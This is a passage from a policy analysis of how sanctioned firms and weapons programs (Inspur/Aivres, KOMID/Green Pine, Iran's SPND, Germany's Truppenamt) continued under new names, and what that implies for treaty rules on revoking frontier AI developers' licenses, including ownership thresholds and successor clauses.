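It is less clear whether Aivres's own purchases were legal. Aivres bought its chips as an American company that was not on the Entity List, but American law forbids any company, anywhere, to buy restricted products on behalf of a listed one. The legality of the purchases therefore depends on whether Aivres was acting for Inspur. The unchanged offices and staff show that Aivres is the same business Inspur used to own, but the evidence that Inspur still directs it remains circumstantial. Four officials told the New York Times that the government had begun looking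 into Aivres, but the state of the inquiry was unclear. Nvidia said that it does not support diversion of its products and sells only to well-known partners.

The government has had several opportunities to restrict Aivres by name. In March 2025 it listed six Inspur subsidiaries but not Aivres. That October, Senator Tom Cotton (2025) wrote to the Commerce Secretary about Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China, and cited a report that some of its chips had passed through an Inspur subsidiary. In November 2026 the government listed Megaspeed and related companies, seven in all, but the list in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) does not include Aivres.

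Newer rules may restrict Aivres's trade, and they apply without anyone having to determine who controls it or prove that it is a successor. Guidance issued in May 2026 is based on the country of a buyer's ultimate parent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies.

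The Wire China found evidence linking Inspur to two more companies, Rithmax and Maginfra, both owned by local governments. Rithmax gave Chinese regulators phone numbers that Inspur subsidiaries also use, and it describes four of its servers in the same words as Inspur. At least 22 inventors on its patent applications share names with inventors at an Inspur subsidiary, and 22 matches are much less likely to be a coincidence than three. The evidence linking Maginfra to Inspur is weaker. Its address is in the same office complex as one used by an Inspur subsidiary, and it registered in February 2025, a month before the United States listed six Inspur subsidiaries. Rithmax and Inspur did not reply to The Wire China, which could not reach Maginfra.

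Maginfra later signed a $162 million contract to supply computer equipment to an arm of the China Development Bank. Reuters reported that it had also won a license to buy Nvidia's H200 chip. If Maginfra is a continuation of Inspur, it obtained that license as a new applicant. Because the city of Jinan owns all of Maginfra, a search for shares held by Inspur would have found none.

### KOMID and Green Pine

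The Korea Mining Development Trading Corporation, or KOMID, exports missiles and conventional weapons for the North Korean government. A UN Security Council committee listed it on April 24, 2009, which obliged all member states to freeze its assets. KOMID then transferred many of its activities to Green Pine Associated Corporation, according to *Korea Mining Development Trading Corporation (KOMID)*, a profile by Iran Watch, a website that tracks weapons suppliers.

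The committee listed Green Pine on May 2, 2012. According to the United Nations' summary of the reasons, Green Pine had taken over many of KOMID's activities and was responsible for about half of all North Korean arms exports. Green Pine specialized in submarines, military boats and missile systems. It had exported torpedoes and technical assistance to Iranian companies, and Iran was also one of KOMID's missile customers.

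North Korea moved part of KOMID's work to Green Pine and kept both companies. The UN summary still calls KOMID the country's main arms dealer, and the United States imposed new sanctions on it in 2015. A regulator who expected one organization to close and another to open would have misread this case. Green Pine still fits the definition of a successor, since it took over a substantial part of KOMID's activity.

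The public record does not show how investigators found the link. The UN summary gives a conclusion without the evidence or the date of the transfer, and it records no reply from either company. The case is therefore less useful than the Chinese ones for working out detection methods, although the finding has more official weight. No government has made a comparable finding about Nettrix or Aivres.

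The American sanctions of 2015 applied to KOMID "with all subunits or successors". Wording like this covers a successor company from its first day, so officials do not need a new decision to restrict it. They still have to recognize the company as a successor, and so does any bank or exporter that deals with it.

### How many months

| Listed organization | Continued as | Rebuild time | Detection lag |
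|---|---|---|---|
| National University of Defense Technology, February 2015 | An alias | Unknown | At most 52 months |
| Sugon, June 2019 | Nettrix | About 6 months | 63 months |
| Nettrix, March 2025 | Changkuai, if the link is real | None | At least 16 months by July 2026 |
| Inspur, March 2023 | Aivres | None | At least 42 months by September 2026 |
| KOMID, April 2009 | Green Pine | Unknown | Rebuild time and lag together: 36 months |

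Nettrix's rebuild time is measured up to its founding. Hiring everyone and opening accounts with suppliers must have taken somewhat longer, which would lengthen the rebuild time and shorten the lag by the same amount. Even so, Nettrix existed for 63 of the 69 months between Sugon's listing and its own, or 91 percent. Nothing in the other cases suggests that this was exceptional, though the Changkuai figure depends on circumstantial evidence and the Aivres figure assumes that Inspur is still involved in the business.

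A server maker needs engineers, a factory and suppliers willing to sell, so it is easier to rebuild than a frontier AI developer that has lost its data centers. But if a state leaves the data centers in place and changes only the organization running them, the developer could plausibly resume work under a new name in six months, as Nettrix did, or continue without a gap, as Aivres did.

Listing a company can take years even after officials have found it. American officials opened their investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and listed it in November 2026, at least about two years later. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list in June 2025, the month after investigators asked for its sales records, and so stopped supplying it 17 months before the government listed it. Megaspeed is not known to be the successor of a listed company, but the sequence suggests that regulators could cut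 off a company's supply much sooner if chip suppliers had to stop sales during an investigation.

Detecting a successor late helps less than it appears to, because the successor may be needed for only a few years. Asia Times reports that Sugon used the time after 2019 to move gradually to processors from Hygon and another Chinese designer, Loongson. A Chinese financial columnist says that Aivres similarly helped Inspur gain time while Chinese chips improved. By the time officials listed Nettrix, Sugon needed it less. The problem would be worse with AI, because a successor that trained a model for five years would leave behind weights that the state could keep using after the regulator closed the company.

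### What gave the companies away

Reporters and researchers found most of the Chinese links in public records, including patents, website registrations, phone numbers in company filings, shipping data, government purchasing notices and a stock market prospectus. Each record existed because a company wanted something, such as patent protection for its products or a website to find customers.

A laboratory that a state funds in secret would not need to advertise, patent anything or sell shares, and its government could keep its purchases out of public records. The Wire China notes that some buyers' names are already withheld from Chinese purchasing data, which usually means the buyer is a sensitive state organization. Shipping records would remain useful as long as the laboratory imported its chips, and the movement of well-known researchers would be hard to hide completely. Otherwise, investigators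 using the methods that exposed Changkuai and Rithmax would probably find a commercial successor but miss a military one.

Publishing these clues also makes them less useful. A company that has read about Changkuai can register its own website number and rewrite its advertisements in an afternoon, but replacing 22 experienced inventors is much harder. A regulator should therefore give the most weight to clues that a successor could remove only by giving up some of the people or equipment that make it useful.

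### Hidden successors and unwilling states

This record includes only discovered cases. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips diverted to Hong Kong and China and judged that its findings "almost certainly understate" the total. This record must also understate the number of successors. Undiscovered successors have the longest detection lags, so the lags in the table are probably shorter than the average for all successors.

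These four examples overstate the chance that a listed company will continue at all, because reporters have little reason to write about a company that obeyed the restriction, shrank or gave up. A regulator cannot tell from them whether most sanctioned organizations find a way around the rules or only a few do. The examples may also make rebuild times look too short, because attempts that failed or dragged on are less likely to attract notice.

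The sanctions record probably exaggerates how often states would rebuild a developer whose license was revoked and how long a regulator would take to notice. Rivals impose sanctions, while states would join a licensing regime by consent. China never agreed to the Entity List, and its embassy in Washington told The Wire China that the United States uses national security as a pretext to blacklist Chinese companies unfairly. A government that takes this view has no duty to report a company like Nettrix and may see helping it as self-defense. In a licensing regime, the state would have accepted the rules beforehand, could have agreed to let inspectors in, and would have licenses of its own to lose.

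Consent would slow other parts of the process. American officials can list a company by majority vote without hearing from it first, but a state that joined a licensing regime would expect notice, a hearing and some say in the decision. These protections could lengthen the time between finding a successor and restricting it, which was about two years for Megaspeed even under American rules. Consent may also fail when it is most needed, because a government whose leading AI developer has just lost its license could decide that the other members are acting as rivals after all. It would then probably behave much like the governments in the sanctions cases.

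## Programs that continued inside military institutes

Although military successors are harder to find than commercial ones, investigators have traced Iran's nuclear weapons research through five organizations since 1989. Iran denies ever seeking a weapon, and governments that believe the evidence still disagree about how much of the work continued.

No outside body closed any of these organizations, so the Iranian case has no exact equivalent of a revoked license. Iran had promised in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and that promise applied whichever office did the work. A new name therefore gave Iran no legal advantage, but it could still confuse inspectors and supply an innocent explanation.

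### From the Physics Research Centre to SPND

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that countries do not divert material to weapons. An annex to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011), a report to its governing board, traces the Iranian organizations up to that year. The annex begins with the Physics Research Centre, which Iran set up in 1989 at Lavisan-Shian in Tehran. Iran told the agency that the center prepared for nuclear attacks and accidents, advised the defense ministry, and stopped this work in 1998. Other countries told the agency that the center had managed an undeclared nuclear program.

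By the late 1990s or early 2000s, according to the same countries, the center's activities had come together in the AMAD Plan, with Mohsen Fakhrizadeh as executive officer. Its projects dealt with uranium, high explosives and a new payload for the Shahab-3 missile, and most of the work took place in 2002 and 2003. Some ostensibly private companies bought supplies for it. One of them, Kimia Maadan, was a cover for AMAD's chemical engineering and also helped make purchases for Iran's civilian atomic energy organization.

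In late 2003 senior officials ordered a halt, reportedly because they worried about the security situation in Iraq and neighboring countries. Staff stayed on to record what each project had achieved. Equipment and workplaces were then cleaned or disposed of, so that little remained to identify the work. Iran also cleared the whole Lavisan-Shian site within months, saying it was returning the land to the city. A later organization could still start from the records and the people who had written them.

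Some of the activities resumed, and Fakhrizadeh kept the leading role. He first ran SADAT, a defense ministry section with at least seven research centers. These did open work for conventional military purposes, some of it with possible nuclear uses, and relied on university laboratories and students. In mid-2008 he became head of Malek Ashtar University of Technology in Tehran and merged the centers into it. In February 2011 he moved to the neighboring Mojdeh site to lead the Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research, known by its Persian initials, SPND. According to *SPND Legal and Budget Analysis* (Giveh, 2024), he had also headed the original Physics Research Centre.

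| Organization | Period | How it looked from outside | Fakhrizadeh's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics Research Centre | 1989 to 1998, by Iran's account | Protection against nuclear attack | Head, according to Giveh |
| AMAD Plan | About 2000 to late 2003 | Secret; Iran denies that it existed | Executive officer |
| SADAT | By 2005 to mid-2008 | Conventional military research | Head |
| Malek Ashtar University | Mid-2008 to February 2011 | A technical university | Head |
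| SPND | From February 2011 | Defense innovation | Head until his death in 2020 |

The agency knew much more about the years before 2004 than about those after. For AMAD it had over a thousand pages of letters, reports and drawings from one country, which it checked against satellite images, its own interviews and information from more than ten countries. It judged the information "overall, credible". Iran had replied to the documents in 2008 with a 117-page paper, in which it confirmed some of the names, places and organizations but dismissed the allegations as based on "forged" documents and "fabricated" data.

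SPND's detection lag was similar to those of the sanctioned companies. The IAEA publicly named SPND nine months after it began, but the United States did not sanction it until August 2014, 42 months after its start. Giveh dates that start to 2010, which would make both intervals longer. As with Megaspeed, most of the delay came after investigators had found the organization.

### Overt and covert halves

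In 2018 Israel revealed that it had seized part of an Iranian nuclear archive, about 55,000 pages and as many computer files. *Breaking Up and Reorienting Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Albright, Heinonen and Stricker, 2018) uses some of this material to reconstruct what happened around the halt order. Heinonen had led the IAEA's inspections department. The paper describes eight meetings in August and September 2003 at which a technical committee divided AMAD's warhead project into overt and covert parts.

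The committee sorted tasks by whether Iran could explain them as something else. Work that might leave radioactive traces had to be covert, because inspectors had found particles of enriched uranium at several Iranian sites that spring. The covert work also had to be easy to move. The overt work would go to two new university centers and an existing one at Malek Ashtar. On paper the new centers would have no link to the warhead project, but according to the plan, the project's head needed a say in who supervised them. That was the only formal link, so an investigator who checked ownership and budgets would have found two ordinary physics and engineering institutes.

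One defense ministry official told the committee that "the amount of personnel in the overt and covert parts will not decrease." A document dated October 25, 2003, which Israel attributes to Fakhrizadeh, describes the general aim as announcing AMAD's closure while continuing "special activities" as scientific development. Four days earlier, Iran had agreed with the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany to suspend uranium enrichment.

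These documents show what officials planned, which may differ from what they did. Israel chose which ones to release. A professional translator checked Israel's translations for Albright and colleagues, but Israel did not give them the Persian original of the minutes, which include the remark about personnel. The plan fits the IAEA's account from seven years earlier, which describes the same leader and university. However, the agency did not name most of its sources, so Israel may have supplied some of the information in that account too.

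An AI developer could divide its work in the same way, and more easily. Iran had to hide any work that might contaminate a building, but training a model leaves no residue for inspectors to find. Research on better training methods looks the same whether a university does it for a chatbot company or for an army. Only the largest training runs would be hard to explain, because of the chips and electricity they need. A ministry could describe even those as weather forecasting until someone checked what the machines were running.

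### Whether the work had stopped

In 2007, American intelligence agencies concluded with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the fall of 2003, and with moderate confidence that it had not restarted the program by mid-2007. Britain, France, Germany and Israel believed that the program had continued on a smaller scale. Albright and colleagues think the archive proves the Americans wrong. They write that the IAEA, in its final assessment of December 2015, found that some work had continued after 2004 but had no information about any after 2009. Iran told the agency that the AMAD Plan had never existed.

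Part of this disagreement is about what it means for a program to continue. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Sanctions Related to Iranian Nuclear-Related Research with Potential Military Applications* (2025) calls SPND the "direct successor organization" to AMAD, the program that ended before 2004. *Disruption or Dismantlement*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an Axios report that American officials in 2024 still held that work on a weapon had not resumed since 2003. These statements could both be true, because SPND might have kept AMAD's staff, records and leaders together and done research useful for a bomb without trying to build one. American officials had become less sure by 2024, however, since the intelligence director's office had dropped its usual reassurance on this point from its threat assessment.

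A state could also hold an AI developer in reserve. Suppose a ministry's institute hires a revoked developer's 50 best researchers, stores a copy of the weights and trains nothing for a year. The institute is not yet a successor, because it has not resumed the forbidden work, but it could do so within days. A planning document that an Iranian physics institute reportedly wrote in 2007 shows why the researchers matter. It recommended staffing sensitive projects with "individuals who were involved in the relevant calculation projects in the past." A license treaty should therefore require states to report any transfer of a revoked developer's senior researchers or weights to a government body, whether or not training has begun.

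### SPND after Fakhrizadeh

An attack that many observers attribute to Israel killed Fakhrizadeh in November 2020. The Dispatch's *A Sign That Iran Is Still Pursuing Nukes* (2021) reports that the defense minister then promised SPND more money. A year later, Iranian media identified its head as Reza Mozaffarinia, who had been dean of Malek Ashtar and a deputy defense minister. An American estimate from 2019 put SPND's staff at about 1,500. SPND's work had depended heavily on Fakhrizadeh, but by then it also had a budget, a building and a ministry that could supply another director.

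For most of its existence, SPND had no public founding statute. Iran's parliament passed one only in April 2024. According to Giveh, the law exempts SPND from the national audit office, gives it the privileges of military bodies and lets it set up its own companies and research institutes. The armed forces' General Staff sets its research topics. Giveh also notes that SPND's published budget shrank in dollar terms that year and suspects that the money was being moved out of public view. That is plausible given SPND's new independence, but its funding may also have fallen.

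SPND also used companies. The U.S. State Department's *Supporting Snapback of UN Sanctions on Iran with Additional Sanctions* (2025) identifies DamavandTec as an SPND cover company that arranged trips to Russia for Iranian nuclear experts. Its chair headed a physics department at a Tehran university. A military institute may still need a company to obtain foreign parts or expertise, as North Korea's arms exporters needed Green Pine, and investigators can look for those dealings.

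War has since damaged SPND more than sanctions did. Many of the scientists Israel killed in June 2025 were affiliated with it, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Post Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli Strikes*. Israel also destroyed SPND's headquarters that month, according to *Strikes on Iranian Nuclear Sites Signal Resolve To End Tehran’s Nuclear Weapons* (2026) by FDD, a think tank that favors the strikes. Iran had begun rebuilding at Mojdeh, but by early March 2026 an apparently Israeli strike had hit the site again. *Tehran meeting struck by Israel likely tied to Iran’s atomic bomb plans* (Vaisi, 2026) reports that a separate strike on February 28 killed Mozaffarinia and his successor, Hossein Jabal Ameli.

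Estimates of the effect differ widely. *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) describes an assessment by the Institute for Science and International Security that Iran had a low chance of completing a weapon even over one to two years. Before June 2025, Iran could probably have completed one in under six months. Middle East Eye's *US intel says war on Iran has not set back Iran's nuclear* summarizes a Reuters report that American intelligence put the time needed at roughly a year, unchanged since the previous summer.

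It is unclear how much of SPND still functions. In September 2026 Iran appointed a new defense minister, Mehrdad Akhlaghi-Ketabchi. *Iran’s New Defense Minister Brings Extensive Missile Experience and Ambitious Plans* (Lamson, 2026) describes him as a technocrat with 42 years in the aerospace and defense industries. It is also uncertain whether SPND belongs to his ministry under the 2024 law.

### A treaty that forbade reconstitution

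An explicit ban on starting again may not solve the problem. The Treaty of Versailles contained one in 1919. Article 160 dissolved the Great General Staff, the officers who had planned Germany's wars, and all similar organizations, with the provision that they "may not be reconstituted in any form."

The German army set up the Truppenamt, or Troop Office, that autumn, before the treaty came into force in January 1920. Its first head, Hans von Seeckt, had led the General Staff in its last days. The office took over much of the old staff's work, including planning operations, studying foreign armies and training officers. In 1935, when Germany openly rejected the treaty's military limits, the office became the General Staff again.

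The ban's wording was broad enough to cover the Truppenamt, but the treaty also allowed Germany an army of 100,000 men with up to 4,000 officers. Somebody had to organize and train that army, so the Truppenamt had a lawful purpose. Allied inspectors could not object to planning itself. They had to argue that the office did too much of it or planned for the wrong war, and the treaty gave no standard for judging either. The ban had no end date, but the inspectors left Germany early in 1927.

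A ban only on reconstituting an AI developer would run into the same problem, because every large defense ministry will lawfully use AI and employ engineers to adapt and test it. The treaty would also have to name an activity that no ministry may carry out without a license, such as training a model with more than a stated amount of computing power, and limit how much of a developer a ministry may take over once the developer's license is revoked.

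### Leaving the license without a disguise

Iran's nuclear promise and the Versailles ban both applied to the armed forces, but many AI laws do not. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 excludes AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes," "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities," so private contractors can benefit from the exclusion as much as army laboratories. A developer that also sells the same system to civilians remains covered by the Act. But a developer that lost its license and was absorbed by a ministry may have no civilian customers left, in which case the exclusion could apply to it.

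The same gap exists in the Council of Europe's convention on AI, also from 2024, under which "matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope." South Korea's main AI law exempts AI that serves only defense or national security. Governments have ordinary reasons for these exclusions. They do not want to show weapons to civilian regulators, and EU members never gave the EU authority over their national security.

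National laws offer few better templates for a license treaty. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined places that have no frontier developer of their own. It found no binding duty outside the EU for developers to have their models evaluated. Prohibitions covered uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities. A rule about use can lapse when an army becomes the user, whereas a rule about capability would apply to the model regardless of who used it.

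If a license treaty copied the EU's exclusion and the regime then revoked a developer's license, the defense ministry could buy the company's data centers the next day, put its researchers on the military payroll and continue training from the latest weights. Even if the ministry announced all this in a press release, the regulator would have no power to restrict the new laboratory it had identified on the first day, so the detection lag would never end.

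### What the treaty would have to state

The simplest remedy is to attach the license requirement to the work, whoever does it. A clause might read: "No one may train a frontier model on a member's territory or under its control without a license. This applies to armed forces, intelligence services and their contractors, whatever the purpose of the model." A second clause would bar every part of the government from continuing the work of a developer whose license was revoked with a substantial share of that developer's people, equipment or models.

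Military powers might refuse to agree to the first clause, because frontier AI may well be a military technology with no ready substitute. A fallback would be to exempt existing military laboratories from the license, but not anything they take from a revoked developer. A government could then keep its own programs and would give up only the option of using them to continue a revoked developer's work.

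The fallback is easier for states to accept but much harder to enforce. Under the full rule, a large unlicensed training run is a violation no matter whose model it is. Under the fallback, inspectors must show that the model or the team came from the revoked developer, and a military laboratory can claim it reached the same results independently. States that insist on the fallback should at least have to declare the size of their military AI laboratories in advance. If a laboratory with 200 researchers then has 700 the month after a revocation, the government would have to explain the increase.

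Either version requires inspectors to enter military sites, but entry alone is not enough. Iran let the IAEA visit Parchin, a military complex, twice in 2005. The agency chose which areas to visit from satellite images and found nothing relevant. It later came to believe that a building in an area it had not chosen held a large chamber for explosives tests. A data center should be easier to find than one building in a weapons complex, but a military data center also does lawful work, so inspectors would need to check what its machines are running.

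### What the state would give up

Moving a developer into a military institute would be expensive for most governments. A commercial developer raises much of the cost of a frontier system from customers and investors, while a military laboratory would have to get that money from the treasury. SPND, whose published budget was less than one percent of Iran's defense spending, is a poor guide to the cost. The United States or China could pay for a frontier laboratory without much difficulty, but a middle-sized country might have to choose between funding one and buying military aircraft.

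The developer would also lose its public users. Millions of people asking a model ordinary questions expose faults its makers did not think to test for and show which abilities are worth improving. Soldiers and officials would provide some of this feedback, but they are fewer and their tasks are narrower. The loss would matter less for a model meant only for cyber operations or weapons design.

Foreign staff would be difficult to keep, because military laboratories usually require security clearances. Anthropic briefly had this problem under the American order of June 2026. Citizens may leave too. In 2019 the United States imposed sanctions on 31 people and organizations linked to SPND, partly to warn young Iranian scientists that such work could harm their careers. AI researchers with offers from abroad would probably take a warning like that more seriously than nuclear engineers with few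 other employers. A government that forbade them to leave would still have difficulty getting inventive work from them.

Secrecy also slows research. Scientists who cannot publish get less outside criticism and find it harder to recruit students. Iran responded by keeping as much work as possible in the open. By 2024 its defense ministry claimed contracts with 100 universities and 1,200 technology companies. A state with good universities could do the same with AI and keep only the final training secret. This would avoid much of the delay, though each contract would give investigators another lead.

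A developer that openly joined the military would also have trouble with suppliers. It could not dispute the kind of charge that put Inspur on the Entity List, and it would probably lose legal access to foreign chips at once. This would do less harm in a country that makes its own chips.

These losses are greatest for a developer that depends on sales to the public, and smallest for one whose main customer was already the defense ministry, whose staff are citizens with clearances, and whose models nobody outside the government uses. A government has the strongest reason to rebuild the second kind, so a regulator should not count on these losses to prevent it. Customers and independent researchers would also lose the ability to test the company's models, and without a right of inspection the regulator would know less about the work than it did before it revoked the license.

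## Licenses that bind the firm

A state that wants to keep its developer's customers and chip suppliers can register another company without involving the army. Whether the revocation covers the new company depends on how far its wording extends beyond the developer's name. Regulators have tried several wordings. The broader ones cover more successors, but also more organizations unrelated to the revoked developer.

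### From aliases to bans on substitutes

The narrowest extension is a list of aliases, like the nine in Sugon's entry. It deals with a second name and nothing else.

Until September 2025, the Entity List went only slightly further. A listing covered a foreign organization and any part of it in the same country that was not "legally distinct" from it, such as a branch trading under another name (Federal Register, 2025). A subsidiary that was a separate legal entity could keep buying until officials listed it too, even if the listed company owned every share. Officials therefore had to add six Inspur subsidiaries by name in March 2025, two years after listing Inspur itself.

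An ownership threshold automatically covers a listed company's subsidiaries, usually once the company holds half their shares. A control test depends on who can direct a company, whatever share they hold. A shareholder with 40 percent can often choose the board if the other shares are scattered. Control tests catch owners who stay just under a threshold, but someone has to gather evidence about directors, loans and instructions, and officials can reasonably disagree about what it shows. Some of these tests also cover common control, where one owner directs two companies that hold no stake in each other.

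American export law has a slower procedure for denial orders, which bar a person or company from taking part in export trade. Before extending an order to "related persons" under section 766.23 of the export regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security gives them notice and a chance to respond. This is fairer than automatic coverage, but it would also give a successor laboratory time to copy its model weights elsewhere before the order arrived.

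A successor clause need not depend on ownership. The 2015 American sanctions on KOMID, the North Korean arms exporter, included such a clause. Unless the clause also defines a successor, a court will probably apply its existing tests, and corporate and labor courts would often disagree about whether the same laboratory is a successor.

The broadest wording bans substitutes, as the Treaty of Versailles did for the German General Staff. Germany's Troop Office would have broken that ban even if none of its officers had served on the old staff, because it did the old staff's work. This wording goes too far for AI, because it would also ban a licensed competitor from taking over the contracts of a developer that has lost its license. Regulators should welcome such a competitor, since the developer's customers will need another supplier.

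| Wording | Subsidiary of the revoked developer | Sister company under the same ministry | New company with the old staff and no shared owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and aliases | No | No | No |
| Ownership threshold | Yes, at half the shares | No | No |
| Control by the developer | Yes | Only if the developer directs it | Only if the developer directs it |
| Common control | Yes | Yes, with everything else the ministry controls | No |
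| Related-person order | After notice | After notice, if officials can show the relation | After notice, if officials can show the relation |
| Successor clause | If it carries on the work | If it carries on the work | If it carries on the work |
| Ban on substitutes | If it takes the developer's place | If it takes the developer's place | If it takes the developer's place |

### How the 50 percent rule counts

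The U.S. Treasury has long applied a 50 percent rule to the people and companies on its sanctions list. The Commerce Department copied that threshold for the Entity List in its Affiliates Rule.

The calculation starts with the set of listed companies. It adds any foreign company in which members of the set together own at least 50 percent, then repeats this step with the larger set until no more companies qualify. In the examples below, A and B are listed and the others are not.

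| Who owns what | Covered | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A and B each own 25% of C | C | 25 + 25 = 50 |
| A owns 50% of C, and C owns 50% of D | C and D | C joins the set through A, then D joins through C |
| A owns 50% of C and 20% of D, and C owns 30% of D | C and D | C counts in full, so 20 + 30 = 50 |
| A owns 49% of C, and C owns all of D | Neither | C never joins the set |

The rule tests each link in a chain of ownership separately instead of multiplying the shares. In the second example, A's economic interest in D is only 25 percent (half of a half), but D is still restricted. After five links of 50 percent each, A would have about 3 percent of the last company, and the restriction would still apply. In the fourth example, A has 49 percent of D's profits, but D is not restricted. Cleary Gottlieb, a law firm, compares the rule to a light switch, which is either on or off. The reasoning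 is that whoever owns half of a company can probably direct all of it, including whatever that company owns.

When a company's owners face different restrictions, the strictest applies to the company. Cleary Gottlieb gives the example of a company owned 45 percent by a listed military user and 10 percent by an Entity List company. Their combined stake passes the threshold, so the company faces the Entity List restrictions even though they come from the smaller owner. The Treasury, by contrast, generally combines stakes only when the owners are under the same type of sanction.

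Selling to a company can still be risky when a listed company owns only 49 percent of it. The Bureau treats a significant minority stake, or a shared board member, as a "red flag", which means the exporter must look into the risk that the goods will end up with the listed company. If an exporter knows that a listed company has a stake but cannot find out how large it is, the exporter must resolve the doubt, apply for a license or find an exception. Liability is strict, so an exporter who miscalculates the stake in good faith still breaks the law.

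A listed owner can get below the 50 percent threshold by selling 1 percent of a company's shares to a friendly fund. The Bureau kept the power to list such companies individually, and it asked the public whether the threshold should be lower. Owners could avoid a lower threshold the same way, because one that is willing to sell down to 49 percent may also be willing to sell down to 24 percent.

Mondaq's *Commerce Expands EAR End User Controls With New 50 Percent Rule* notes that the rule also does not cover American companies owned by listed ones. Aivres is a California company, so the rule would not have covered it even if Inspur still held every share instead of the reported third.

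### The Affiliates Rule and the trade truce

The Affiliates Rule took effect on September 29, 2025, the day the Bureau issued it. Gibson Dunn's *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls* calls it one of the most far-reaching changes to the Bureau's regulations in years. The Bureau justified the rule by pointing to the kind of evasion that Nettrix's critics describe. Listed organizations could create new foreign companies and deceive exporters into supplying them. Officials then had to write another regulation for each company they found. The Bureau concluded that the old standard was "not sufficient to adequately protect U.S. national security or foreign policy interests."

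According to Cleary Gottlieb, the White House announced on November 1, after trade discussions with China, that it would suspend the rule for a year. The suspension began on November 10. The rule had been in force for 42 days, and a temporary license had allowed some sales to affiliates in selected countries throughout that time, so there is very little evidence of how well the rule works.

Under the Federal Register notice of the suspension, the rule was to return automatically on November 10, 2026. Before then, the United States and China extended their trade truce. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the extension on September 23, after meeting Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026)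 followed in early November and moved the rule's return to January 10, 2027.

China made matching concessions. In April 2025 it had banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to 16 American organizations. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China extended its suspension of this ban by two months. Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that China did the same for some tariffs and port fees and for measures against 11 more American companies.

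The Bureau's extension notice gives no reason for the delay. But the suspension was very likely part of a bargain, because its dates match the truce, the White House announced the first suspension after trade talks, and Ma lists the affiliates rule among the measures that Washington suspended in parallel. Chinese experts quoted in the same article urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as bargaining leverage. They have a point, because trading away a security rule in a tariff deal makes a government's next security argument harder to believe.

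Suspending an anti-evasion rule is a convenient concession because it takes no company off the list, so negotiators can say that every restriction is still in place. The other side benefits considerably, because its listed companies can buy through subsidiaries again. Problems emerge later, when someone finds one of those subsidiaries, and the negotiators may have left their posts by then. Members of an AI licensing regime could easily make a similar deal, leaving a state-backed developer's license revoked but agreeing not to ask until next year whether a new institute nearby is its successor.

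The suspension will have lasted 14 months by January 10 if nobody extends it again. Nettrix appeared about six months after the United States listed Sugon, so 14 months is ample time to set up a successor and start operating it. A published end date also helps the successor, which can buy what it needs before the rule returns.

The American decision to suspend the rule had some merit. It may have saved the listings themselves, which China presumably wanted removed. The Bureau could also still list companies one at a time, as it did with Megaspeed and related companies during the truce. But the rule was supposed to end this piecemeal work, which depends on officials finding each company first.

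A licensing regime could make this trade less attractive. If the successor clause is in the treaty, no member can suspend it alone, and the treaty could require the same vote to suspend the clause as to restore the developer's license. The treaty could also provide that any model a successor trains while the clause is suspended remains unlicensed afterward, so the state would gain time but no lawful model. A member could still quietly fail to enforce the clause at home, which is harder to prove than a published suspension.

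### Why state ownership defeats the threshold

Suppose a ministry wholly owns a developer that has lost its license, and then founds a second company that it also wholly owns. An ownership threshold extends a restriction from an owner to its subsidiaries, so it would cover anything the developer had bought or founded. It would not cover the second company, because the developer holds no shares in it and the ministry that owns both is not under the restriction. Maginfra, the city-owned company with apparent links to Inspur, would fall outside the threshold for the same reason.

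A regulator could try to close this gap by putting the ministry itself on the list. The threshold would then cover every company in which the ministry holds half the shares, which might include a telephone network and the software suppliers of several hospitals. Under the Entity List, all of them would need licenses to buy American goods. Officials would soon face so many requests for exceptions that they would either grant them automatically or take the ministry off the list.

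A common-control test has a similar difficulty. It covers the second company immediately, but also every other organization the ministry directs. The regulator also has to decide who the controller is. If it chooses the ministry, the government can found the new company under a different ministry or a city. If it chooses the state, the test covers every state-owned firm in the country.

How much this matters depends on what the restriction forbids. A ban on buying foreign equipment would seriously harm a telephone company, but a ban on training frontier models would not, because the company had no wish to train one. A license regime can therefore reasonably apply more broadly than a trade sanction, as long as revocation forbids only frontier work. The state's other AI laboratories would still be harmed, but there are probably few of them, and the regulator would already know the licensed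 ones.

The treaty could extend a revocation to any company in which the revoked developer holds half or more of the shares, and to any successor, whoever owns it. Shareholding is easy to check, and the first rule can apply without a hearing. Common control is weaker evidence and should only shift the burden of proof. If the government behind a revoked developer also controls a laboratory that starts or greatly expands frontier work soon after the revocation, the laboratory should have to show where its staff, machines and models came from. Only the rule on successors would cover a ministry's new company, and the regulator would have to prove the succession with evidence from inside the laboratory.

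### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the most fully developed American bill, shows how a rule aimed at firms can miss a new firm. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026. It would license the independent organizations that check AI developers, but not the developers themselves. The government would have to revoke an organization's license for, among other things, submitting a misleading plan or losing its independence from the AI industry.

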